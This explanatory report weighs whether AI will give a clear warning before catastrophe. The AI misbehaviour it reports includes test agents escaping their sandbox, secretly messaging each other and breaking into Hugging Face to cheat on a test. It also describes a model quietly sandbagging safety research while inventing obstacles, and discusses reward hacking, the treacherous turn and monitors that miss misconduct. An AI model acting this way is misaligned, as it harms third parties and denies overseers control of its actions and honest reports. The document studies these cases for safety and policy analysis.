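Trends in small models can also be too encouraging. Canale proves that if the total effort is a sum of parts growing at different rates, measurements on small models will underestimate how fast it grows in large ones. Suppose one part starts at 100 and grows with the square root of model size (α = 0.5), while another starts at 1 and grows with size to the power of 1.5 (α = 1.5). Making the model 100 times larger increases the total about 20-fold. The next hundredfold increase in size multiplies it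 by about 500, because the second part, which started as about 1% of the total, now makes up nearly all of it. Canale makes no claim about which pattern holds for the strongest models.

A training method that reduces a problem in small models can make it worse in larger ones. *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (2026) examined reward hacking, in which a model scores well by exploiting flaws in the grading instead of doing the task properly. Consistency training suppressed reward hacking in 58% of runs on models with 7 to 20 billion parameters, but in none of ten runs on models with 70 billion, where the problem got worse. For emergent misalignment, in which training on a narrow kind of bad behaviour makes a model misbehave more generally, the share of successful runs rose from 61% in the smaller models to 100% in the larger ones. Predictions based only on the smaller models would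 have overestimated how well the method works against reward hacking in larger models and underestimated how well it works against emergent misalignment.

Other results are more encouraging. In *Turning the Spell Around* (2025), researchers found a direction in a model's internal activity associated with safe behaviour and strengthened it. A direction taken from a Qwen2.5 model with 14 billion parameters made the 32-billion version safer, and one taken from the larger model made the smaller one safer. But both models belong to one family, and the larger model's direction worked better on the smaller model than the smaller model's own, whereas developers of superintelligence would have to transfer safety methods from weaker systems to stronger ones.

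Changing the situation can matter as much as changing the model. *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* (2026) tested an extra training stage, before the final one, meant to give a model good motives. The effects carried over inconsistently to behaviour that the researchers hadn't demonstrated, and a small amount of conflicting data could override them. Most of the tests used a single, fairly simple setting. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026) cautions that a fix for one cause of a problem may not work when the problem has a different cause. For example, a model that lies under pressure may need a different remedy from one that lies because a user told it to.

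These findings are evidence against both the view that nothing carries over and the view that gradual progress will make every method reliable. They are weak evidence about the first critical try, since none of these models could have taken over the world. A more useful test would be to predict how a method will work on the next generation of models, publish the prediction and then check it. *Alignment Forecasting* (2026) is a step towards this. In its benchmark, forecasters predict from the training data whether a model will start giving misaligned answers. Marks's view would be more plausible if developers made many such predictions about their strongest models and were usually right, while repeated surprises would favour Yudkowsky's.

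Small steps help only if the early ones reveal the danger in the later ones. A participant in the discussion of *Irretrievability* argued that if a nuclear bomb might ignite the atmosphere, it doesn't help to test one a tenth as powerful first, then one a fifth as powerful. The miscalculated Bikini test of 1954 exposed more than a thousand people to serious levels of radiation, as Nielsen recounts in *Which Future?* (2026), but its designers could correct their mistake afterwards because it was survivable.

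Some researchers hope to use early AI to make later AI safe. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (2025) outlines an argument for trusting an AI trained through debates between AIs. The argument relies on developers continuing to correct the system while it is in use, so it only works if no single mistake matters too much. That condition probably won't hold for the most dangerous superhuman systems, but it might hold for an early AGI working in careful conditions, which could then do essential alignment research. Yudkowsky allowed in the 2026 discussion that a large group of AIs would count as a victory if they could keep the world stable and recognize that they couldn't yet align their successors. Someone would still have to align those AIs well enough to believe what they said.

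### When engineers learn from a failure

On January 27, 1967, a fire during a launch rehearsal killed the three astronauts of Apollo 1. In the online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares use this accident to explain when people can learn from a failure. NASA understood the spacecraft well enough to work out what had gone wrong and change the design. Six of the seven later missions that set out to land on the Moon succeeded.

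NASA's investigators never established exactly what started the fire, though they suspected an electrical fault. They did find out why it was so deadly. The cabin contained pure oxygen at high pressure and a lot of flammable material, and its hatch opened inwards, so the crew couldn't get out. NASA changed the cabin air used on the launch pad, replaced much of the flammable material and fitted a hatch that opened outwards in seconds. Engineers can evidently learn from an accident without explaining every detail, if they know enough to remove the conditions that made it dangerous.

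Yudkowsky and Soares also admire the investigations that follow air crashes, which they credit to the US aviation authority, although a separate safety board leads them. Aviation needed more than one attempt to get such investigations right. In January 1954 a Comet, the first jet airliner, broke up over the Mediterranean. Engineers made dozens of changes to guard against every cause they could think of, and the planes returned to service in March. Another broke up in April. Investigators then put a whole fuselage in a tank of water and varied the pressure to imitate thousands of flights. The cabin wall eventually split because repeated pressurization had weakened the metal.

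According to Yudkowsky and Soares, AI developers still make changes to their models without understanding what causes the problems. When a model misbehaves, its developer retrains it until it misbehaves less often. In August 2025, Yudkowsky and Soares pointed out that sycophancy was still a problem, months after well-publicized cases in which it had led to psychosis and suicide. They argue that nobody could trace the sycophancy to a cause inside the model because developers grow AI through training and don't design its parts.

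This is too pessimistic about what developers can find out. In May 2025, OpenAI published an analysis of a ChatGPT update that had made the model much more sycophantic, and blamed it partly on a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The analysis doesn't explain what changed inside the model, but it may be enough to prevent the same mistake, much as NASA could make a cabin safer without finding the spark. Christiano also thinks Yudkowsky is unreasonably pessimistic about interpretability, the study of what happens inside AI models, though he agrees that it is hard.

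Unlike crash investigators, developers can keep an exact copy of the AI that misbehaved, put it back in the same situation thousands of times and change one thing at a time. They can learn a lot this way if the AI can't tell the experiment from the original situation. If it can tell them apart, it may behave well every time, and repeating the experiment will only make developers more confident in the wrong conclusion.

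## Whether AI will give a clear warning

Developers can learn from an early failure only if somebody notices it, and governments rarely act on a danger until enough people agree it is real. The fourth link in the argument is that AI will produce signs of danger, but people will be able to dispute each one until it is too late. Nobody had much evidence to test this claim against until July 2026, when AI models escaped from a test at OpenAI and broke into another company's computers.

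### Reasons to expect no alarm

Yudkowsky's 2017 essay on fire alarms starts from an experiment that the psychologists Bibb Latané and John Darley published in 1968. Students filled in a questionnaire while smoke seeped into the room. The smoke was reported by 75% of the students who were alone. Someone reported it in only 38% of the groups of three students, compared with the 98% (1 − 0.25³) expected if each student had been as likely to act as one alone. Only 10% of students reported it when they sat with two people whom the researchers had told to ignore it. Each person checks whether the others are worried, sees them trying to seem calm, and decides that there is probably no fire.

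Yudkowsky thinks a fire alarm works by ending this stand-off. An alarm is weaker evidence of a fire than smoke coming under a door, since most alarms are drills or faults. But everyone knows that everyone else has heard it, so nobody looks foolish for walking out. He argued that nothing would do the same for AI, and that privately worried people would keep waiting for a signal that made it respectable to say so.

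The experiment may exaggerate the problem. Peter Fischer and colleagues combined several decades of studies in 2011 and found that having other people present did less to discourage helping when the emergency was dangerous. Katja Grace argued in *Beyond fire alarms* (2021) that groups can also recognize a danger gradually, as evidence builds up and people talk about it. The United States, for example, banned CFCs from most spray cans without anything like an alarm.

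Gradual evidence has its own drawback, which Yudkowsky and Soares call the Lemoine effect. In 2022, Google engineer Blake Lemoine announced that a chatbot called LaMDA was conscious. Few experts agreed, and Google fired him. Anyone who later makes the same claim about a better system will remind people of Lemoine.

Yudkowsky and Soares expect the same to happen with attempts to escape. In the online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It*, they recall that around 2010 people sometimes argued that the world would take notice if an AI ever lied to its creators or tried to escape. By August 2025 models had done both in tests, and the response was "a collective shrug". People had reasons to shrug, since the models had misbehaved only a small fraction of the time, in artificial situations, and might have been playing a role. But Yudkowsky and Soares expect that a slightly more serious attempt will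 then seem like an old story, and so will the one after that.

They also doubt that the damage will grow in proportion to AI's ability. An AI a tenth of the way to superintelligence won't destroy a tenth of the planet, just as apes a tenth of the way to being human didn't get a tenth of the way to the Moon. If they are right, AI could cause almost no harm until shortly before the catastrophe.

In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom explained why AI's safety record might keep improving before a catastrophe. He argued that an AI with goals its developers would object to does best to cooperate while it is weak, because they could still switch it off. He called the moment it stops cooperating the treacherous turn. In one of his stories, early self-driving vehicles crash, better software makes crashes rarer, and people conclude over many years that smarter AI is safer AI. That is true of every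 system in the story except one clever enough to cooperate only while it is weak, but by then the people who predicted disaster have lost credibility.

People could draw the wrong lesson even from a serious accident. Yudkowsky and Soares suggest that if a terrorist used AI to make a biological weapon, companies might reply that they had to hurry to build a better AI to defend against pandemics.

### Reasons to expect clumsy failures first

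A misaligned AI will give no warning only if, at every opportunity, it correctly judges that an attempt would fail and holds back. Developers run huge numbers of copies of a model in many situations, and some copies will presumably make mistakes. If 300 agents each had an independent 1% chance of acting too early, the chance that at least one would do so would be about 95% (1 − 0.99^300). This fits Marks's expectation that AI systems will try to deceive people before they are good at it.

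The weak point in this calculation is the assumption of independence, because copies of one model tend to reason alike. If one works out that it should wait, the others may too.

Waiting may also be a bad strategy for the AI. Companies replace their models every few months, and a model with unusual goals can't count on its successor sharing them. It might do better to act now, even with a poor chance of success, than to wait until it has no chance, at least if it cares about what happens after it is replaced.

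Holly Elmore, who leads the campaign group PauseAI US, has a more basic objection to waiting for a warning shot. In Elmore's view, an event is a warning shot because of its effect on the people who see it. If so, the prediction that a warning shot will make people act is true by definition, and it doesn't help anyone tell whether the next accident will be one. The same accident could alarm someone who already had some idea of what AI might do and leave someone else unmoved.

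### How people read a near miss

Experiments on near misses support Elmore's point. In *How Near-Misses Influence Decision Making Under Risk* (Dillon and Tinsley, 2008), students and people who worked for NASA or its contractors judged the manager of an unmanned space mission who had skipped checks because time was short. Some participants read that the mission had succeeded. Others read that a design flaw had caused a problem, which the spacecraft survived only because of the sun's position at the time. A third group read that the flaw had led to the loss of the spacecraft. Participants rated the manager about as highly after the near miss as after the success, and lower after the loss, although the manager had made the same decisions each time.

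In another experiment, Dillon and Tinsley gave everyone the same figures on how often equipment failed, but gave one group an extra paragraph about earlier near misses. That group felt the danger was smaller and was more likely to choose the riskier option.

*Why Near-Miss Events Can Decrease an Individual's Protective Response to Hurricanes* (Dillon, Tinsley and Cronin, 2011) found the same pattern with hurricanes. People who read that they had come through earlier storms by luck were less inclined to protect themselves from the next one. The participants included professional risk analysts and members of the public, and Newswise reported that the finding held for both groups when they were asked about evacuating.

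A near miss can have the opposite effect if people notice how close it was. Tinsley, Dillon and Cronin (2012), in *How Near-Miss Events Amplify or Attenuate Risky Decision Making*, distinguished resilient near misses, which look like disasters that people avoided, from vulnerable ones, which look like disasters that almost happened. They tested this with stories about a house, a Caribbean cruise and an oil rig. A family whose house comes through a storm untouched may decide that the house is in a safe spot. If a tree also falls on the car they have just got out of, they are more likely to prepare for the next storm.

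*Near-miss events, risk messages, and decision making* (Dillon and Tinsley, 2015) compared people who read about a harmless near miss, a near miss with obvious signs of harm, or neither. Reading about the harmless near miss made people less likely to protect themselves than those in the other two groups. It also made them more optimistic in general but did not change their appetite for risk. Dillon's *Close encounters* suggests that a near miss changes how dangerous a threat feels more than how likely people think it is.

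It can be reasonable to feel somewhat reassured when a disaster doesn't happen. Suppose a homeowner thinks a bad storm has either a 10% or a 50% chance of flooding the house, and considers the two equally likely, which makes the overall risk 30%. If a bad storm hits and the house stays dry, the 10% figure becomes almost twice as likely as the 50% figure, and the overall risk falls to about 24%. But if the storm turns away at the last minute, the dry house is no evidence of how it would fare in a storm, and the estimate should stay at 30%. The people in these experiments seem to have treated a storm that turned away like one that hit and did no damage.

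Evidence from real storms is weaker. In 1996 many people in South Carolina evacuated for Hurricane Bertha, which hit North Carolina instead. Kirstin Dow and Susan Cutter found that this unnecessary evacuation played only a minor part in their decisions about Hurricane Fran later that year. For *Factors of influence on flood risk perceptions related to Hurricane Dorian* (2024), de Wolf, Robinson and colleagues interviewed 871 Floridians as Dorian approached in 2019, and 255 of them again several months after it had missed. They were less worried the second time. But people would probably worry less once a hurricane had gone, whether or not it had hit them, so this doesn't show that the near miss made them complacent.

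### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well several models could find and exploit weaknesses in software. It had cut them off from the internet and reduced their usual safeguards to measure the most they could do. Of the 898 tasks, 198 had never been solved by any OpenAI model. Some of the agents, copies of a model that work through a task on their own, got onto the internet and searched for the answers. On the weekend of July 11 they broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, and obtained a limited amount of private data.

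Nobody had told the agents to do this. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), most of them had already found the right answer by cheating, but believed the test would also check how they got it. OpenAI's version of the test didn't, so the break-in gained them nothing. Agents that were supposed to work separately had found ways to leave each other messages and divided up the work. Some refused to join in because they judged it unethical, and some tried to stop the others from copying private data.

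There had been earlier signs. Agents had begun leaving messages in May, and by the end of that month one OpenAI team had seen them do this and had also seen an agent reach the internet. In early July the agents overloaded an internal service until it failed. The people who handled the failure fixed the service and let testing resume, but their leaders didn't know about the messages. Similarly, before September 11, the people who had one of the flight-school clues mostly didn't have the other.

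OpenAI concluded that, with hindsight, some of these signals should have led to an earlier response. That is probably true, but Yudkowsky's point about the O-rings also applies here. Judging how badly the company missed the signs would require knowing how many other things looked equally strange to its staff that spring but came to nothing.

OpenAI also found that its current system for monitoring models' written reasoning would have alerted staff more than a day before the agents got into Hugging Face. The company had not been running that system on these tests. But it used what it learned from the incident to get better at detecting this kind of behaviour, so the result may overstate how well the monitor works. A fairer test would use an incident that the monitor's designers had not seen.

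Similar cases at other companies soon became public. Between July 30 and September 9, Anthropic disclosed four incidents in which its Claude models had broken into real systems during security tests. The models had been told that their environment was simulated, but a setup mistake had connected them to the internet. In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026), Anthropic judged that the models had discounted evidence that the environment was real and had pursued their tasks recklessly, but it found no attempt to hide their actions. Meta confirmed a break-in of its own in August, according to CNN. In September, the Indian Express reported that Google's Gemini had entered three companies' systems.

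### What companies and governments did

The first bill came on July 23, two days after OpenAI's disclosure. Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act, which would require large developers to be able to shut down their most powerful models if the Secretary of Homeland Security ordered it. They cited the break-in, but *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face* notes that the draft dates from July 13, before anyone outside had heard of it. This matches Kingdon's description of an existing solution being attached to a new problem. The bill didn't fit the incident especially well, because developers would have to report only certain serious events that happened outside structured testing, and the July incident began during such testing.

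By July 29 more than 1,000 employees of leading AI companies had signed the open letter "Pacing the Frontier", which asked the US government to support an international effort to develop ways of controlling the pace of automated AI development. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reported over 1,200 signers the next day. They included the chief scientists of OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta. OpenAI also endorsed the letter as a company, but its statement, quoted in Zvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, put the need for a slower pace "at some point in the future".

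The letter did not commit anyone to slowing down, and Soares thought it was too little, too late. But it partly served as a fire alarm. The journalist Shakeel Hashim, quoted in Astral Codex Ten's *Highlights From The Discourse On The Hugging Face Incident*, thinks its main purpose was to let people at each company know that the others might be willing to stop if everyone did. Yudkowsky had said in 2017 that this kind of shared knowledge was missing. The break-in's contribution is less clear, because a letter with so many senior signers probably took more than eight days to organize.

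The companies' own pauses went further than the letter. OpenAI announced on August 18, in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), that it had stopped reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release. Reinforcement learning is a late stage of training that rewards a model for good results. OpenAI's largest planned run of this kind was still on hold. The company gave two reasons, the break-in and early evidence that a forthcoming model, Astra, might be dangerously good at hacking, so it isn't clear that the break-in alone would have led to the pause. Fortune (2026) reported on September 2 that Anthropic had also paused training of unreleased models for several weeks.

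These pauses cost the companies time and money, but they were voluntary and short. By November the public could use Astra.

Politicians responded mostly with statements. On September 4 the New York State Assembly (2026) published a letter in which the main sponsors of three state AI laws called the models' behaviour "a warning shot to us all" and urged the companies to work together on slowing down. In September a British parliamentary committee called for a law on AI. On November 30 the prime minister, Andy Burnham, asked other countries to agree that humans must always keep control of AI, and announced that Britain would pursue a "Manchester Compact" during its 2027 G20 presidency. He indicated that international principles should come before a British bill.

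Since August 2, an existing European Union law has allowed the European Commission to evaluate general-purpose models, restrict their sale and fine their providers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported on December 4 that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic as soon as that month. The companies may have a defence, since some lawyers argue that an exemption for research covers this kind of testing.

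American officials had also used binding powers, but before the break-in and for other reasons. Their actions suggest that governments can stop a model when they want to. Fortune (2026) reported that the Trump administration had spent the two months up to late July restricting some advanced models and selectively releasing others, and that Anthropic had suspended two of its models for several weeks to comply with export controls.

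Governments adopted two binding conventions five months after Chernobyl. Four and a half months after OpenAI's disclosure, the strongest official response was an investigation under a law passed in 2024, and it had not yet opened. But Chernobyl spread fallout across Europe, and it would be surprising if a break-in that hurt nobody had led to a treaty as quickly.

### How good a warning it was

An accident can lead to real limits on AI only if it comes early enough for people to respond and makes an impression on them. It helps if it happens suddenly, because people get used to things that build up slowly, and if it surprises them enough to change their minds. They also have to blame AI for it, and then want less AI development instead of more. The July incident fit some of these conditions well and others poorly.

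| Condition | July 2026 | Met? |
|---|---|---|
| Timely | The models were weak enough for people to shut down, and nobody was hurt | Probably |
| Visceral | It shook people in the industry, but the public lost no service and saw no damage | Weakly |
| Sudden | The break-in took days and the news came out within a week or so, but similar cases followed for two months | Mostly |
| Unexpected | It surprised some people, while others had predicted it for years | Partly |
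| Attributed to AI | OpenAI confirmed that its models had done it | Yes |
| Backlash | Employees asked for ways to slow AI down, while companies promised better security | Partly |

The break-in at Hugging Face was nearly left untraced to any particular model. Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) reports that when Hugging Face announced the break-in on July 16, it knew that an AI agent was responsible but not which model powered it. OpenAI made the connection on July 20, the day after one of its own security alerts, and announced it on July 21. If OpenAI had missed the alert or kept quiet, people might well have assumed that criminals were using a chatbot.

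Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said in late July that this was the first security incident he had felt "viscerally", and that the company might have to pace its development to give society time to adapt. Scott Alexander, who writes Astral Codex Ten, found it hard to understand how someone who had read the arguments about AI risk could react this way, since those arguments made such an event entirely predictable. But he also saw some hope in the reaction, because people who take an obvious problem seriously only when it happens will at least do so then, and they may get a few more chances before AI is capable enough to avoid giving them any.

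The security researcher Thomas Ptacek, quoted by Willison (2026), believed that a freely available model from 2025 could have done much the same with the right tools. He was surprised only by how weak OpenAI's test environment was. His account makes the models seem less impressive, but it is not very comforting, because it implies that the ability to do this had existed for about a year before it made the news.

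Near-miss research predicts that people would disagree about an event like this one. Some would see it as resilient because Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion, no OpenAI customer lost anything, and OpenAI later found that the instructions and software it uses in ChatGPT could reduce the models' tendency to attack infrastructure more than a hundredfold, while others would see it as vulnerable because the agents were loose for a week and were only trying to get answers to a test.

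Alexander criticized the economist Tyler Cowen for taking the first view. As Alexander understood him, Cowen was reassured by how little harm the first such attack had done. Alexander compared this to a patient with a new cancer diagnosis who feels better because the first symptom is only a mild cough. The comparison works if rogue AI will get worse, as cancer is already known to do. Someone who doubts that has learned from the events of July that models will break into things, but not that later break-ins will be much more harmful. Alexander's evidence that they will be is that AI keeps improving. This is a good reason to expect more capable attacks, but weaker evidence of what the attackers will be trying to do.

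People also tended to find support for what they already wanted. Hugging Face promotes AI that anyone can download and use. Its chief executive, Clem Delangue, said in OpenAI's July 21 announcement (OpenAI, 2026) that safety would come from working in the open, with AI available to every defender. OpenAI concluded that defenders should apply for access to its most capable models. Platformer's *A big week for AI denialism* complained that few people seemed ready to face the implications. Perhaps few were, but many did draw conclusions, usually ones they already held.

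### A warning that the monitors missed

The July agents wrote openly about what they were doing, and a monitor could have caught them if OpenAI had been running one. On November 4, in *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks*, the company described a problem that its monitors mostly missed even though they were running. Its model GPT-6 Astra had done worse work on some safety research without telling anyone. Staff had seen it abandon working solutions and invent obstacles.

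Researchers gave the model matched coding tasks and varied the stated purpose. It completed about 10% of the graded items when they described the work as safety research and about 16% when they described it as research on making AI more capable. An earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, showed almost no gap. The gap grew during reinforcement learning, but OpenAI could not find the exact cause.

Someone using the model would hardly notice a gap like this, because the model fails most of these items either way. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 16% to 10% by the usual statistical standard, a researcher would need about 490 items of each kind, assuming the results are independent, which is more than anyone would collect through casual use.

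The drop went with ethical doubts about the work, some of which involved teaching models to evade monitors, and it doesn't amount to a plot. OpenAI thinks an open refusal would arguably have been right in many of those cases. The concern is that the model didn't refuse openly. Many developers plan to use AI for alignment research, and a model that quietly does this work badly could leave them with less safety than they think they have.

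The episode is evidence for both sides of the dispute about warnings. The monitors missed most of the behaviour, and there was no sudden event to make the public notice. But people noticed the behaviour while the model was still weak enough to study, and the company published its findings. The known cases include only problems that somebody detected, so nobody can say how many similar ones remain undetected.

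### What each side can claim

Those who expected no clear warning can point to how little the law changed. They can add that, apart from OpenAI's hold on its largest planned run, the companies paused training for only a few weeks, which suggests they will give up little for safety while their rivals keep working. Yudkowsky and Soares were less accurate about the public mood. In 2025 they wrote that when AIs tried a little harder to escape, it wouldn't be news. This attempt was news for weeks and helped persuade OpenAI to halt some of its training. They could answer that it was a big step rather than a small one, and that the Lemoine effect will appear in how people react to the fifth or tenth break-in. There had already been several by September, so it may soon be possible to check this prediction.

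People who expect flawed systems to fail first got something close to what they had predicted. The models did something plainly dangerous while people could still stop them, and were clumsy enough to crash one of OpenAI's own services a week beforehand. Two companies then changed how they train and monitor their models, which is the kind of learning Marks and Christiano have in mind.

However, the agents were trying to cheat on a test, not gain power over people, so their clumsiness is weak evidence about a system that wants power and has good reason to wait. Some of the July agents stayed out of the attack and wrote that it was wrong. They may well have meant it, but an agent only waiting for a better opportunity could have written the same thing.

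## Ways to decide before a disaster supplies the evidence

About 100 experts wrote the International AI Safety Report under the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, with the backing of some 30 countries. The report calls the difficulty of acting on disputed signs the "evidence dilemma". According to its first edition, published in January 2025, precautions based on limited evidence may prove useless or unnecessary, but waiting for better evidence may leave society unprepared, or with no time to act if AI suddenly improves. The 2026 edition repeats this and warns that acting too early can entrench measures that don't work.

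Acting early is easier to justify when a mistaken measure can be reversed. Biologists relaxed the Asilomar rules within a few years, but nobody could undo the swine flu vaccinations of 1976. Waiting makes sense only if better evidence will arrive in time. If humanity cannot recover from a first failure with superintelligence, the catastrophe itself may be the only conclusive evidence.

The four main proposals are to stop development, set thresholds in advance, release AI in steps, and make society better at coping with whatever happens.

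### Stopping until alignment is understood

Yudkowsky and Soares accept all five links of the argument and want an international ban on developing superintelligence. They think a company or country achieves little by holding back alone, since a superintelligence built anywhere could kill people everywhere. They would gather the most powerful AI chips in places that inspectors can monitor, outlaw research into more efficient methods, and be willing to destroy a data centre run in breach of the rules. They hope the ban would give people time to enhance human intelligence, so that smarter researchers might solve alignment.

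In November 2025, MIRI researchers published a draft treaty along these lines. It would ban training any model with more than 10^24 operations, about a twentieth of what outside researchers think OpenAI used for GPT-4, released in 2023. A limit like this weakens as methods improve. If the computing needed for a given ability falls to a third each year, a system that takes 10^26 operations today will fit under the limit in a little over four years. The ban therefore has to cover research as well as chips.

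A halt suits a situation in which people couldn't recover from the first serious failure, because it delays the first attempt that has to succeed. But nobody has said what evidence would be enough to end it, and an AI that deceives its developers could look safe when it isn't. If people are as bad at preparing for unprecedented disasters as Yudkowsky believes, they are also unlikely to agree, before anything has happened, to the precaution that requires them to give up the most.

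### Thresholds set in advance

A developer can promise to take particular precautions if its models become capable of something dangerous, without anyone having to predict when that will happen. People who favour such "if-then commitments" agree that waiting for a disaster is a mistake, but they expect tests to reveal dangerous abilities first, so they reject the claim that AI will give no usable warning. An agreed threshold could serve as the fire alarm that Yudkowsky thought AI would lack, because everyone would know beforehand what crossing it meant.

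OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* has two such levels. If a model reaches the "High" level, OpenAI doesn't release it until OpenAI has sufficiently reduced the risks. At the "Critical" level, the company also requires safeguards during development. An internal group recommends what to do, but OpenAI's leaders can reject its advice.

Anthropic made the best-known commitment in 2023, when it promised to pause training if its models' abilities outpaced its safety measures. In May 2025 it released Claude Opus 4 with stricter safeguards because it couldn't rule out that the model would help people make biological or similar weapons. But in February 2026 it removed the pledge to pause. According to Gulf News, Anthropic reasoned that if it paused alone, less cautious rivals would dominate and make the industry less safe overall. Mengesha and colleagues write that under the new policy, any slowdown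 depends on what Anthropic's rivals verifiably do.

Anthropic thus kept the promises that cost it money and dropped the one that might have made it lose its position. It still paused some training after the July break-ins. On November 30 its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that it had put off the main stage of training for its next model from November to January. *Sam Altman Says He's Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast* (Landymore, 2026) reports that Anthropic will also wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to improve later ones. A company can evidently pause without a pledge, but outsiders can't count on a pause unless the company has pledged one.

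OpenAI's threshold did lead to precautions that delayed work and required more computing. On August 7 the company decided that its Astra model might have reached the Critical level for hacking. It began monitoring Astra whenever the model used tools, and it kept many training and testing jobs on hold until they met stricter security rules. OpenAI estimated that monitoring added roughly 20% to the computing used to run the models it watched. But OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face almost four weeks before that decision.

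If the first serious failure left no chance to recover, a threshold would have to be well below the dangerous level, and the developer would have to respect it. Mengesha and colleagues note that companies' published thresholds differ substantially and that no one can reliably confirm when a model has crossed one.

### Why a warning might not slow a race

The economist David Tan has a model of why fear of a catastrophe might not restrain competitors. In *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (Tan, 2026), two rivals race to deploy AGI. Whoever deploys first pays a cost *I* and, if the AGI is aligned, wins a prize worth *V*. The chance of alignment is π. If the AGI isn't aligned, each rival suffers a loss *D*, whoever deployed it. When the loser gets none of the prize, the average results are:

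- for the rival who deploys first, π*V* − (1 − π)*D* − *I*;
- for the other rival, −(1 − π)*D*.

The expected loss from a catastrophe is the same whether a rival goes first or second, so it cancels out and the advantage of going first is π*V* − *I*. Suppose the prize *V* is worth 100, the cost *I* is 10, the chance of alignment π is 90% and each rival would lose 2,000 in a catastrophe. Going first then yields an average of −120 and coming second yields −200. If an accident convinces both rivals that they would each lose 20,000, the averages become −1,920 and −2,000. Going first is still better by 80, so Tan concludes that a warning shot alone won't slow the race.

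The result depends on assuming that the winner takes everything, that both rivals would suffer equally, and that if one holds back, the other will deploy with the same chance of failure. If neither deployed, both would get zero, which is much better than −120. Tan discusses a RAND Corporation model by Lisa Abraham, Joshua Kavner and Alvin Moon in which rivals choose whether to cooperate before a race begins, and can settle into mutual restraint if the danger outweighs the advantage of being first. The two models' results differ mainly because Tan's rivals are already racing and have no reason to expect each other to stop.

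A warning shot could also change people's estimate of π, the chance of alignment. In the example, the advantage of going first disappears if π falls to 10%, because 0.1 × 100 − 10 = 0. So even in Tan's model, an accident could stop the race if it persuaded both rivals that they would almost certainly lose control, but a fall from 90% to 50% wouldn't be enough.

The danger can speed up the race if each rival thinks its own methods are safer. Suppose a company gives itself a 90% chance of success and its rival 85%. With *D* at 2,000, that difference adds 100 to the advantage of going first (2,000 × 0.05), and if *D* doubles, it adds 200. Jacob Coxon, a researcher who resigned from Anthropic, described much the same attitude there. Gulf News quoted a post in which Coxon wrote that the company believes nobody else will act responsibly, so it has to build the technology itself.

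This is a problem for Krueger's hope that leaders will hold back once they understand that AI could kill them. The rivals in Tan's model understand this, but a rival that held back alone wouldn't save itself. But the model is too strict to describe how the companies behaved in 2026, because Anthropic and OpenAI both paused some work without an agreement. Presumably neither thought a few weeks would decide who won.

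Tan suggests two remedies. Developers could put up a large deposit before deploying AGI and lose it if they went ahead without independent safety certification. Because they would pay before any catastrophe, the penalty wouldn't depend on courts surviving one. The ideal deposit is twice what each rival would lose in the catastrophe, which nobody could afford, but a smaller one would still help. Rivals could also share the prize. In the example, the loser would have to receive about 49% of it to remove the incentive to deploy too early.

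### Releasing AI in steps

OpenAI has long preferred to release AI gradually and learn from how people use it. In 2019 it released its GPT-2 model in stages because it feared misuse. By March 2025 it thought it had been too cautious, given the model's abilities. It explained that it had once expected AGI to arrive in a single moment, but now saw the first AGI as one point in a series of increasingly useful systems, and thought the way to make the next system safe was to learn from the current one.

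On this view, people can avoid a fatal first failure because each system will be similar to the one before. In *Our principles*, Altman (2026) acknowledged that a good outcome wasn't guaranteed and promised to correct mistakes along the way. TechRadar took its headline, *We will learn quickly and course correct*, from that promise. The weak point of this view is that lessons from weaker AI may not hold for AI strong enough to take over.

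The July break-in showed a simpler problem, that people can see a warning and carry on, as OpenAI did in May. In August the company began to require stronger evidence of alignment throughout training, and told staff to pause any activity that triggered its most serious alert unless they could show within 30 minutes that the alert was false. On September 28, in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, it argued that developers should have to document the safety of any frontier reinforcement learning run before continuing it. Ideally they would do this with a "safety case", a structured argument from evidence like those used in aviation and nuclear power, but OpenAI admits that it can't yet make one as rigorous. By November it had concluded that isolated test environments alone couldn't contain highly capable models, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security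 incident* (2026).

These changes move some of the learning from after a model's release to before the next stage of its training. OpenAI still judges its own evidence, but outsiders will see more of it. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that four research organizations will have access to OpenAI's internal systems, and that one of them, METR, will examine its largest reinforcement learning run. California has also sued OpenAI, and the state's attorney general counts the break-in as one of 80 incidents that showed a loss of control.

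Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, went further on November 30. They proposed limits on how far superintelligence may surpass people, which developers could raise as safety methods improve. NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026) reports that they argued even a perfectly aligned system could slip out of human control, and that they would rather never build superintelligence than give up that control. This is close in principle to Yudkowsky and Soares's view, except that Altman and Brockman expect developers to be able to tell when it is safe to take another step.

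OpenAI's proposal would base the limits partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. A perplexity of 4 means the model is as unsure of the next piece of text as if it were choosing among four equally likely options. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) notes that perplexity is hard to compare between companies and misses improvements that come from having a model reason step by step. It adds that outsiders can't check OpenAI's figures, because the company measures them on its own private code, and that the proposal leaves open who would enforce the limits.

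### AI as a normal technology

In *AI as Normal Technology*, an April 2025 essay, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor compare AI with electricity and the internet, which changed the world over decades. Factories took about 40 years to get the full benefit of electric power because owners had to redesign buildings and working methods around it. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to spread at a similar pace, especially where mistakes are dangerous, which would give people time to find and correct faults. They therefore reject the idea that developers are approaching a single decisive test.

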